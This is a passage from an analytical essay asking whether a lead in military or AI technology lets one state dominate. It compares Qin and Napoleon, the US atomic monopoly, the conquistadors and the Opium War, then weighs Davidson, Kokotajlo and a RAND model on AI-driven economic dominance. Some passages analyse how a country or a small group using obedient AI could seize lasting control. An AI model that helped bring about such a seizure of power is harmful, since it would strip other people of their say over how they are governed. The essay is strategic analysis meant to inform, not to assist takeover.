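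Much of the dispute is about what counts as balancing. Austria fought France, lost and made peace, then went back to war in 1809 and again in 1813. Schroeder's side gives more weight to the treaties, while Whiteneck gives more weight to the wars. A state that goes to war to check a stronger one is balancing even if it loses, so Whiteneck has the stronger argument about Austria. Whiteneck's case is weaker for Prussia, which stayed out of the war for years at a time.

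The more important difference from China is that Napoleon's enemies could recover from defeat. Austria lost to France repeatedly but still had an army to send against it in 1813, whereas Han and Wei never recovered after Qin crushed them in 293 BC.

### Whether the land decided it

Many writers think Europe's geography was enough to keep it divided. The geographer Jared Diamond popularised the idea that mountains, forests and indented coasts "fractured" Europe, while great rivers connected China. The historian Walter Scheidel makes a broader case in *Escape from Rome*, his book about why nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. By his figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's 2019 post of the same name, one state dominated East Asia in 68 percent of the years from 220 BC to 1875, whereas Europe had a balanced system in 98 percent of the years he counted.

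Scheidel told Stanford News (2019) that Europe lacked the large river basins that supported centralised power elsewhere, and that mountains and long coastlines divided it into smaller units. He also stresses Europe's distance from the Eurasian steppe, a grassland that he says in Rorotoko supported "mobile challengers" to settled societies. Ko, Koyama and Sng likewise trace the contrast between China and Europe to how geography shaped the outside threats each faced.

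Hui answers that the lands Qin united had serious barriers of their own, including the Qin and Taihang mountains and the Yellow, Yangtze and Huai rivers. Dingxin Zhao disagrees, saying she has evidently never travelled around Qin's old territory. East of the pass that guarded Qin's homeland, the country gradually opens out, and beyond Luoyang it is flat. Qin had also taken Sichuan, from which its armies could sail down the Yangtze and attack Chu from behind.

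He also thinks distance matters more than mountains. Hui herself notes that Paris is nearly three times as far from Moscow as Qin's capital was from Qi's. A theatre of war three times as long and three times as wide covers nine times the area, and before railways an army had to cross it on foot. Europe's theatre also stretched from hot Spain to frozen Russia, where cold killed much of Napoleon's army, as Dingxin Zhao observes.

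*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tests the geographical explanation with a simulation. It divides the world's land outside Antarctica into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Each hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs in five-year steps to AD 1500. Hexagons with more productive farmland get into border conflicts more often.

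If states A and B fight over a border, A wins with probability

*a* / [(*a* + *b*)(1 + *d*)]

where *a* and *b* are the total productivity of the land each state holds, and *d* measures how hard the ground is to conquer. The winner takes one hexagon. Suppose A has three times B's resources. On flat, temperate ground, where *d* is 0, A wins 75 percent of the time and B wins 25 percent. In very rugged country, where *d* is 2, A wins 25 percent of the time, B about 8 percent, and two wars in three end without either side gaining land. Wars across the sea are rarer, and a state can send only a third of its resources overseas. Border hexagons sometimes break away, especially on difficult ground.

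The simulation ran 30 times. The index of unity equals 1 when one state holds everything and 0.2 when five states hold equal shares. The table gives the results for China and western Europe.

| Version of the simulation | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Real terrain, climate and farmland | Index passes 0.5 around AD 500 and nears 1 by 1500 | Index still about 0.2 in 1500 |
| No obstacles from terrain, climate or sea | Unites first | Unites a few centuries later |
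| Equally productive farmland everywhere | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| No obstacles and equal farmland | Unites at a pace comparable to Europe's | Unites at a pace comparable to China's |

Either feature alone is enough for China to unite before Europe, and the difference disappears only when the researchers remove both. The location of the mountains matters. North China has one large, fertile plain with other plains beside it, while the Alps and Pyrenees separate several European regions of similar size. The amount of high ground does not explain the difference, since about a third of China's traditional farming area lies above 1,000 metres, compared with 6 percent of Europe.

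The model is good evidence that China was easier to unite than Europe, but it explains much less about Qin. In its basic version, every unification begins in one of three plains in the centre and east of China. Some begin in Qin's homeland in the north-west only when the model includes the steppe and the region's easily worked soil. The model also lets a conqueror use everything its new land produces, at least where that land isn't across the sea. Hui's theory is about how a state becomes able to do this, and in her account most European governments never did.

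The simulation also leaves out alliances and strategy. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect that including them would widen the contrast between Europe and China, because Europe's several centres could ally, while weaker Chinese states would see no point in resisting a power that held the north. They say balancing in China was probably never a workable equilibrium. But Chinese states kept would-be conquerors in check for three centuries, and a coalition beat Qin as late as 247 BC.

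Adding the steppe to the simulation speeds up Chinese unification only slightly. This does not refute Scheidel, because the simulation treats the steppe as a route for armies and land for herding, while his argument is about the raiders who came from it. Rome is harder for a purely geographical account to explain, since it did rule much of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think its rise probably depended on unusual circumstances, including its skill at absorbing its Italian neighbours. Rome also raised armies from its population on a scale that Europe did not see again until the French Revolution, which fits Hui's theory well.

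### Shared culture and national feeling

Hui disagrees with writers who think China was easier to unite because its states shared a culture. She follows the historian John Fairbank in comparing ancient China as a whole with Western Christendom, where France and England shared a civilisation but did not unite.

Dingxin Zhao bases a better version of the argument on nationalism. He says that before modern nationalism, ordinary people cared little who ruled them, and educated men served whichever court would employ them, as Shang Yang did when he left Wei for Qin. Once Qin had defeated a ruling group, its subjects had no strong reason to keep fighting. By Napoleon's time people had begun to think of themselves as citizens of a nation, and Spaniards fought the French long after their regular army had lost. Hui thinks the war in Spain began Napoleon's downfall, but she attributes the guerrilla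 resistance to his release of defeated soldiers. Both explanations may be right, and the Spanish case alone is not enough to judge between them.

Shared norms could also have protected European states from one another. Castro suggests that Luxembourg survived between dangerous neighbours partly because Europeans had come to accept the idea of sovereignty, and that Qin would have conquered it. Hui agrees that European rulers seldom broke diplomatic rules without an excuse and did not massacre defeated European armies, although they used such methods against colonial peoples. She accepts that norms may explain this, but notes that rulers also had a practical reason for restraint when they needed defeated states as allies.

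### How far two cases can settle the question

Dingxin Zhao objects mainly to Hui's method. He argues that finding a cause by comparison requires cases that are alike in most respects, and ancient China and early modern Europe differ in countless ways. He also thinks a single contrast, such as the First Emperor's success and Napoleon's failure, is too easy to explain. He offers distance, nationalism and the strength of Britain's supposedly weak institutions as alternative explanations, and each sounds reasonable. He thinks a theory deserves more confidence if it explains several outcomes at once, such as why China acquired both an empire and a bureaucracy.

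He further accuses Hui of obscuring changes over time. Early Chinese states also weakened themselves by granting conquered land to nobles, who then grew too strong for their rulers. This helped to destroy Jin. Deceit on Qin's scale became normal only late in the period. If both the Chinese and European systems began with weak governments, the difference lies in how they changed, which a comparison of their general character can miss.

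Hui deliberately chose unlike cases to look for the same causes in very different settings, and she does not say that mobilisation alone decides the outcome. This is a reasonable defence, but she has six reasons for Napoleon's failure and only one case to test them on, so she cannot say how much of it came from weak mobilisation and how much from distance, nationalism or British money.

Comparing a state with its own past avoids part of this problem. France had the same mountains and coasts under Louis XIV as under Napoleon, and many of the same rivals, but it conquered far more after the Revolution. Qin also expanded much faster after its reforms than before them. Castro objects that Napoleon's conquests and reforms happened so close together that either could have caused the other. France introduced mass conscription in 1793, before most of its large conquests, which weakens this objection.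 These changes are the best evidence that mobilisation extends a state's reach, but France's defeat suggests that it is not enough for universal domination.

Hui thinks one state nearly conquered Europe and that no law guarantees the next attempt would fail. She notes that after 1815, industry became essential to military strength, and better administration and communications made distant conquests easier. European states still could not conquer one another permanently, but they used these advantages to take much of Asia and Africa.

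## What happened when one state held a large technical lead

Qin won mainly through organisation, so the evidence on technical leads has to come from cases where one side had weapons the other could not yet make. The American atomic monopoly is the most important of these cases because the Soviet Union, which did not yet have the bomb, was also a great power.

### The atomic monopoly in numbers

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. No other country had the weapon until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The political scientist Paul Avey describes the balance of forces in those four years, with figures for the American stockpile, in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of his book *Tempting Fate*.

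| Year | Bombs | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

In 1952 the United States tested the first hydrogen bomb, which released more than twice as much energy as all 170 bombs in its 1949 arsenal would have.

The bombs were also hard to deliver. From 1946 until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 American aircraft could carry them, all in one group based in New Mexico. They could not reach the Soviet Union from there, so they would have had to move to foreign bases first. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and in mid-1948 the assembly teams could make only two ready per day, so 50 bombs would have taken 25 days. In late 1948 General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for atomic attack, and ordered a practice raid. No crew hit its target.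 Over 303 runs the typical miss was about three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy the target.

*Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995), an official Air Force history, dates the decision to build a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947 and notes that tight budgets then held the force back. So for more than half of its atomic monopoly, the United States had the bomb but no serious programme for using it on a large scale.

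The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within 30 days of mobilising. In March 1949 the British estimated that the Western powers could muster only ten divisions and some brigades to meet a Soviet attack.

### What American planners thought the bomb could do

American planners expected to lose the opening campaign of any war with the Soviet Union. Their troops would retreat to Britain and the Suez area while bombers attacked Soviet industry. The United States would then raise a large army to retake Europe or threaten Russia itself. Avey compares this to fighting the Second World War again with atomic bombs. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, found the same basic strategy in every plan of the period. In 1948 the planners considered attacking the Soviet people directly to break their will, but decided against it because they did not know whether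 it would work.

In May 1949 a committee of US officers assessed the current war plan, which called for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. In its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), the committee estimated that the attacks would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, kill as many as 2.7 million people and cause 4 million other casualties. But it did not expect the Soviet government to surrender or lose its hold on the country. It thought the bombing would make most Soviet people more willing to fight, and that the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe before fuel shortages slowed it.

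These estimates assumed that every bomb reached its target, which LeMay's practice raid made look very optimistic. The Soviet Union had also lost some 27 million people in the war against Germany without surrendering. The committee still wanted the United States to use the bomb early, because nothing else could damage Soviet industry so fast and early use would greatly reduce Allied losses in the rest of the war.

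### Why the United States did not turn the monopoly into control

The American nuclear monopoly is a common example in arguments about decisive strategic advantage. In KatjaGrace's online reading group on Bostrom's book (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and replacing the bombs it used while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. This reply is more convincing for 1946, when the United States had nine bombs, than for 1949, when it had 170.

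Some senior Americans wanted to strike first. Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued for a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons. The board that evaluated the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini wanted the United States to be ready to attack before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff passed this advice to President Truman without trying to discredit it, but it never became policy. Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile attributes the outcome to uncertainty about what would justify such an attack and to the American ideal of never striking first.

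The United States probably lacked the means to subdue the Soviet Union for most of the nuclear monopoly, and its president was unwilling to try at any point during it. The case therefore can't show what a more ruthless government would have achieved with the arsenal of 1949.

The bomb may have restrained Stalin somewhat. He gave up his request to occupy part of Japan after Truman refused it, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, and dropped his demands on the Turkish Straits. But communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Stalin cut the land routes to West Berlin to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state. He was careful to leave the air routes open, although jamming Allied radar would have been enough to seriously disrupt the airlift that supplied the city. He ended the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted.

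Avey thinks fear of atomic attack contributed to this caution, though he grants that there is little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders considered during the blockade. He finds Soviet behaviour most consistent with the historian David Holloway's view that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, for fear of seeming weak.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

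After Hiroshima, Stalin told his scientists that "the balance has been broken" and ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The government spent heavily on the project while much of the country was still in ruins.

Spies inside the American project greatly helped the Soviet programme. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved the Soviet Union months or even years. A 1994 article from the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. If two years is right, the American monopoly would otherwise have lasted until 1951, by which time the United States had more than 400 bombs. The Soviet Union also captured uranium in central Europe at the end of the war, which by its own account saved at least another year.

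Stolen secrets could not replace competent scientists. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), describes a bitter dispute in Russia over how much credit the spies and the scientists deserve. For the hydrogen bomb, the evidence favours the scientists. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on early American ideas for the weapon, but they did not work. Soviet scientists pursued one of them in vain until 1954, while their first hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953, was their own design.

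Most Americans expected the nuclear monopoly to last beyond 1949. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, cites CIA estimates from 1948 and 1949 that gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* quotes the Nobel laureate Arthur Compton, who said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. The United States learned of the 1949 Soviet test only because it had recently built a system for detecting distant explosions. Moscow said nothing about the test until Truman announced it three weeks later. Holloway thinks the test might have remained secret if it had not been detected, in which case the United States would not have known that its monopoly was over.

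### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Technical leads have sometimes given far more control than this. In a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo describes three conquests in which small European forces with somewhat better technology defeated much larger opponents.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. The city rose against him in 1520, and he escaped with heavy losses. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and took the city after a hard fight.

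Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. A civil war had just ended, and an epidemic had swept the country. Pizarro invited the emperor to a meeting, captured him in an ambush, and gave orders through him before killing him and installing puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, later led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and the Spanish did not complete the conquest until 1572.

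From 1506, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque tried to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports, usually with about a thousand men. His enemies had gunpowder and sometimes more cannon than he did. His attack on Aden, which guarded the way to the Red Sea, failed in 1513, so Kokotajlo's claim that Albuquerque had completed his plan by that year is too generous.

Kokotajlo argues that technology alone cannot explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken over Mexico. He thinks the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests, while their victims had never faced such invaders. He concludes that a small force with a modest advantage can occasionally conquer large parts of the world.

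The native allies weaken that conclusion. In the final attack on Tenochtitlán, Spaniards made up at most about 1 percent of Cortés's army. He took charge of a large rebellion more than he defeated an empire with 1,000 men. Kokotajlo counts the alliances as evidence of Spanish skill, and winning them did take skill. But Cortés could recruit so many allies only because so many people already hated the Aztecs, which is not something a conqueror can count on.

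Disease is the other main objection. According to Macmillan's textbook account *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, smallpox did as much as military resources and strategy to let Cortés take the Aztec capital. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox arrived only after the Spanish had first held the city and fled, that it also killed their allies, and that Afonso succeeded without it. He adds that even if disease had cut Aztec and Inca strength by 90 percent, the Spanish would still have been vastly outnumbered. His critics answer that a society losing that many people may stop functioning, because officials and commanders die too.

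Europeans left most of the African interior unconquered until the late nineteenth century, even though many African states were no better armed than the Aztecs. Disease killed the invaders there until quinine gave them some protection from malaria. This suggests that disease strongly affected whether a technical lead produced lasting rule. Afonso's example is consistent with this, because he took ports that ships could supply and did not try to govern the empires behind them.

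### Britain and China, 1839 to 1842

Britain went to war with China in 1839, after a Chinese official destroyed a large quantity of opium owned by British merchants. Britain's technical lead over China was much greater than Cortés's had been over the Aztecs. Its iron steamer *Nemesis* could move upriver against wind and current, into waters where China's generals had not expected to fight a navy. In January 1841 the *Nemesis* helped destroy a squadron of Chinese war junks near Guangzhou. In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangtze, and cut the route that carried grain to Beijing, and the Chinese government made peace within weeks.

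At the time of the First Opium War, China had about 400 million people and, on paper, about 800,000 soldiers, while Britain never sent more than about 20,000 men. Britain won Hong Kong, an indemnity and access to five ports. It neither gained nor sought control of China's government. Like the leading sea powers that Levy and Thompson studied, Britain mostly wanted trade.

Britain did come to rule India, but it won its first victories there before it had steam warships, with a smaller technical lead. Most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indians paid from Indian taxes, and the company could ally with some princes against others. Like Cortés, it had local people to fight for it and help it govern. Britain had no comparable force in China, and when a rebellion nearly overthrew the Qing dynasty in the 1850s and 1860s, Britain eventually helped the dynasty survive.

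### Why Japan caught up and China did not

China and Japan faced the same Western lead in the middle of the nineteenth century. In 1853, American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry steamed into Tokyo Bay to demand that Japan open its ports. British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860. Both countries had to sign treaties that limited their tariffs and exempted foreigners from their courts.

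Beginning in 1861, Chinese officials responded with the Self-Strengthening Movement, from which Hui took her term. They built arsenals at Shanghai and a navy yard at Fuzhou, hired foreign instructors and bought warships abroad. The movement's leaders wanted Western technology without much change to the institutions that used it, and officials still rose mainly through examinations in the Confucian classics. Provincial governors ran most of the projects and paid for them partly with local taxes on trade. The new armies answered largely to the men who had raised them. When the French destroyed the fleet at Fuzhou in 1884, Li Hongzhang, the movement's most powerful figure, kept his northern warships out of the fight.

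By Hui's test, the Self-Strengthening Movement looks more like a set of expedients than reforms, because the government relied on regional strongmen for soldiers and money.

In Japan, a group of samurai, members of the hereditary warrior class, overthrew the shogun's government in 1868 and ruled in the name of the Meiji emperor. In 1871 they abolished more than 250 domains, whose lords had kept their own armies, and replaced them with prefectures under the central government. Over the next two years they made schooling compulsory, introduced conscription and replaced the old rice taxes with a money tax on the value of land. In 1876 they ended the payments that samurai families had lived on. Many samurai rebelled the next year, and the new army, made up largely of conscripts, defeated them. The government used the old Chinese slogan "rich country, strong army", and its reforms resembled Shang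 Yang's.

China and Japan went to war over Korea in 1894. China had the two largest warships in East Asia, both built in Germany, but it had bought no major ships since 1888, and the court had spent naval funds on a palace. The Japanese fleet was faster and had more quick-firing guns. At the battle of the Yalu River in September, China lost five ships and Japan lost none. China ceded Taiwan to Japan the following year. By 1905 Japan had also defeated Russia, a European great power.

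Japan had some advantages that its reformers did not create. It was smaller and easier to govern from one centre, and it did not have to fight a civil war on the scale of China's, which killed perhaps 20 million or more. The new government also came to power by force, so it owed less to the old order. China's leaders depended on the people whose privileges a real reform would have removed. Kaufman and colleagues found the same obstacle in other empires.

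### Horowitz and Ding on who gains from a new technology

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) summarises the political scientist Michael Horowitz's general explanation for such differences, adoption capacity theory. The theory holds that how fast a military innovation spreads, and whom it helps, depends on its financial cost and the organisational change it requires. The financial cost depends on the price of the equipment and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organisational change is harder if the innovation alters what an armed force thinks its main job is, or threatens the standing of the people who run the force, such as the fighter pilots in an air force.

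The Royal Navy developed the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used it mainly to find targets for its battleships, which it operated better than anyone else. The American and Japanese navies treated the carrier as a floating airfield and transformed naval warfare. Horowitz thinks leading armed forces are especially prone to this mistake, because officers find it hard to argue for disruptive change when their side is already ahead.

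The theory fits China and Japan well. China could find the money for warships, but creating a national army would have meant powerful people losing their positions. Japan accepted both the expense and the loss of positions. The theory also helps explain why the Soviet Union got the bomb so quickly. The bomb was extremely expensive, but a separate secret organisation could build it without disturbing the army or the party. The theory does not cover whether the leader can win before others adopt the technology, because it concerns the speed of diffusion rather than the use of a lead.

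Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, focuses more on whole economies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he criticises the common view that a country rises by being first in a new industry and taking most of the profits before others arrive. He thinks the most important technologies are general-purpose ones such as electricity, which have many uses but take decades to spread. The country that spreads them most widely gains the most, and its success depends largely on training enough ordinary engineers.

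Suppose a technology raises the output of any firm that adopts it by 50 percent. Country A invents it, and 1 percent of its firms adopt it each year. Country B starts five years later, but 5 percent of its firms adopt it each year. Just over a year after starting, B overtakes A. Twenty years after the invention, 20 percent of A's firms and 75 percent of B's use the technology, which has raised A's output by 10 percent and B's by 37.5 percent.

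Ding's main examples are industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine-made, interchangeable parts through more of its industry and became the larger economic power. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States did more to spread computers through the rest of its economy.

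In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that general-purpose advances and long-run economic shifts have often mattered more than particular weapons. They cite the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. It served commerce, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. The *Nemesis* fits the argument too, because a commercial shipyard near Liverpool built it. Chinese arsenals could copy a steamship, but they were not surrounded by thousands of workshops that already worked with steam and iron.

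Ding's theory explains slow changes in economic rank, but not what happens if one country uses a new technology to disarm another before that technology has spread. If AI spreads faster than electricity did, the theory is not a reason to doubt that a short lead could bring dominance.

### Which leads gave control

The table sets out how large each lead was and what came of it.

| Case | Size of the lead | How long it lasted | How it ended | Control |
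|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States over the Soviet Union, from 1945 | Sole owner of atomic bombs, but with few bombers and a much smaller army in Europe | 4 years as a monopoly | Soviet test, with help from spies | None, though it may have encouraged caution |
| Cortés over the Aztecs, from 1519 | Steel, horses, guns and ships, with at most about 1,000 Spaniards | Throughout the 2-year war | The Aztec empire fell first | Full, with native allies and smallpox |
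| Pizarro over the Inca, from 1532 | Similar, with 168 soldiers at first | About 40 years | Conquest, despite a major rebellion | Full, after civil war and an epidemic |
| Afonso in the Indian Ocean, from 1506 | Better ships and armour, but little or no advantage in the number of guns | About a century | European rivals arrived with ships as good | Key ports only |
| Britain over China, from 1839 | Steam warships and much better guns | About 70 years | The Qing dynasty fell in 1912 without catching up | Hong Kong and trading rights |
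| Western powers over Japan, from 1853 | Steam warships and modern guns | About 50 years | Japan's reforms | Unequal treaties, which Japan had escaped by 1911 |

Neither the length nor the size of a lead decided how much control it gave. Britain stayed ahead of China for seventy years without ruling it, while Cortés destroyed the Aztec state in two years. The gap between a country with atomic bombs and a country without them looks at least as wide as any other in the table, yet that lead gave the least control.

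In the full conquests, the conquerors found large numbers of local people to fight for them and captured a ruler whose subjects were used to obeying a central government. The other cases lacked both advantages. Qin gained something similar when it took over states whose officials already answered to a capital. The United States had neither in 1948. Its planners expected bombing to unite the Soviet people behind their government, and it would have had to raise an army before it could occupy the country.

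Britain and Afonso wanted trade more than territory, and Truman did not want a war, so they might have taken more control than they did. Truman's reluctance matters less, because before 1949 US officers doubted that the bomb could force the Soviet Union to surrender.

Rivals avoided defeat when they could copy the leader's technology in time. The Soviet Union copied the American atomic bomb with the help of capable physicists, good spies and a government that could direct money as it chose. Japan adopted Western technology in the nineteenth century, helped by a government willing to abolish the samurai class, from which its own leaders came. The Aztecs captured Spanish weapons but were defeated before they could learn to make them.

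None of these leads closely resembles the one Aschenbrenner expects. The American atomic monopoly was a lead in a single weapon, which could destroy cities but not occupy them. AI that could also do the work of soldiers and officials might give a state the manpower that Cortés got from his allies and the United States lacked. That would remove the obstacle that most clearly limited the leading states in these cases, but only if the machines could hold and govern territory in addition to winning battles.

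## Whether a lead in AI would grow or be copied

A state that hoped to hold territory with machines would first have to keep its lead in AI long enough to build them. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years and Britain's lead over China lasted about seventy, mostly because of differences in how well the rival copied. A lead in AI might outlast both if the leading state could use its AI to get further ahead. Better AI could help design its own successor, and a richer country could buy more chips to run it on. Whether the lead grew would depend on whether these effects worked faster than copying.

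### How one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) gives two arguments that the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively.

Davidson's main argument is that with AGI and capable robots, a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. Economic output has doubled roughly every 30 years, and if two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. A country cannot now quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but with AGI and robots it could, by spending the output on building more of them. That added labour would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would rise. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth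 much.

Suppose, for illustration, that an economy's annual growth rate is 5 percent multiplied by its size. Country A starts at size 1.25 and country B at size 1.

| Year | A's output | B's output | Ratio | A's growth rate | B's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 6.25% | 5% |
| 12 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 15 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 100% | 20% |

If both had grown at a constant 5 percent, the ratio in year 15 would still be 1.25. The formula must stop applying before year 16, when it makes A's output infinite, but by year 15 the ratio has already quadrupled.

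B stays four years behind A from the start through year 15, but A's lead in output grows because four years of progress make a bigger difference to output as growth speeds up. Because the lag stays at four years, B would catch up about four years after A's growth levelled off. Davidson accepts that a leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and that others would then draw level, so he adds an argument about resources.

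Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90 percent of the world's output could claim 90 percent of the energy and materials in the solar system, and it would keep that share after its rivals had caught up technologically. Davidson isn't sure whether a country with only 60 percent of output could claim more than 60 percent of those resources. That would require a large advantage to arriving first, and other countries might resist if they saw it coming. So this is a stronger argument that a large lead could become permanent than that a country could gain one.

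### What trade and copying do to the argument

Countries that trade freely grow more like one economy than like several. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the rest of the world had the same AI and traded freely among itself, it would outgrow the United States. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

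He thinks the leader in AI could get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. This estimate works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American to foreign output, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

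Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and on suppliers in many other countries. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of the world's output would keep that majority and still be on course to outgrow the rest. He thinks the leading country would more likely withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms. He considers the loss small because he assumes that output would by then be doubling every year or even every week. An economy growing at 5 percent a year would need about 22 years to recover from the same loss, so a government could not sensibly cut itself off until the acceleration was well under way.

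Davidson is troubled most by the objection that other countries could copy the leader. A country at the frontier has to make discoveries, while others can borrow them, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its R1 model partly with training techniques that American companies had developed. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph relating performance to the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Even a government that guards its laboratories would find it hard to stop rivals from buying a robot and taking it apart.

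Ordinary commerce would spread the technology too. Even if the United States had the best AI, most of the world's factories and workers would be elsewhere, and AI is most valuable when combined with them. American companies would therefore compete to sell AI services to German manufacturers, for example. Those manufacturers would build new robots in Germany, and each generation of robots would build the next one there. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban some of its companies' most profitable sales and risk losing those customers to Chinese suppliers.

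Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips, or if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government. His condition is close to Victoria Hui's view of Qin, because both make the outcome depend on how completely a government can direct its own society. The United States, where private firms hold the lead, does not obviously meet this condition.

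A bloc's members might also hesitate because some of them could be left behind next. If 51 people out of 100 could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country could forbid part of its economy to break away.

Davidson also considers a company acting alone, with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of factories and robots, and nine months before a rival catches up. If its equipment doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion of equipment, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. He estimated that equipment would take about a year to double just after AGI, so he thought this unlikely. He later judged it more plausible, because by that stage AI might already have improved itself well beyond AGI.

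### Whether copying could keep pace

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks Davidson expects too much from copying. He argues that spying, leaks and reverse engineering happen at human speed, and would not speed up just because the leader's AI did. Suppose the leader makes progress at 100 times the normal rate, and a rival's engineers need six months to understand and reproduce a new product. By the time they finish, the leader has made another 50 years of progress at the normal rate. Kokotajlo adds that the leader would be harder to spy on, because AI systems would do the sensitive work and few or no people would have secrets to sell.

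Davidson replied that copiers have clues that inventors lack, so AI ought to speed up copying at least as much as inventing. If the rival's AI also made copying 100 times faster, copying would take about two days, and the rival would be behind by six months of progress at the ordinary pace, as it would be today. If its AI made copying only 25 times faster, copying would take a week, and the rival would be behind by two years of ordinary progress. The disagreement therefore depends on how good the follower's AI is. Kokotajlo was considering a period when only one country has superintelligence, while Davidson was considering followers that use slightly worse models of their own or rent the leader's.

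Davidson estimated that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more cleverly. He agreed that a follower might then be too slow. But he expects gains from better software to run out eventually. Followers would then get AI almost as good as the leader's, and could use it to catch up if the leader still needed years to build its factories.

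Kokotajlo expects the factories to follow the software so quickly that the leader would already own most of the world's useful equipment. On his assumptions, even a country the size of Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson doubts that the amount of equipment would so soon be doubling every three months or less. He also thinks that companies such as ASML and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC could demand a large share of the gains, because they could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead.

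Kokotajlo's scenario therefore requires both a lead that is long relative to the speed of progress and factories that multiply quickly. The length of the lead can be roughly measured today, but nobody has direct evidence about how fast robots could build more robots.

### RAND's model of two blocs

The economist Tobias Sytsma turned the dispute into a mathematical model in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until a rival can no longer catch up. Sytsma stresses that the term describes a gap in resources, and he takes no position on whether a country with this advantage could make others obey.

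The model has a leader and a follower and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is (*X*), how widely their economies use it (*Z*), and how much hardware they have to run it on (*H*). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Six numbers control how the gaps change.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
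|---|---|---|
| λx | Yearly rate at which a technology gap changes by itself: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI widens it | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
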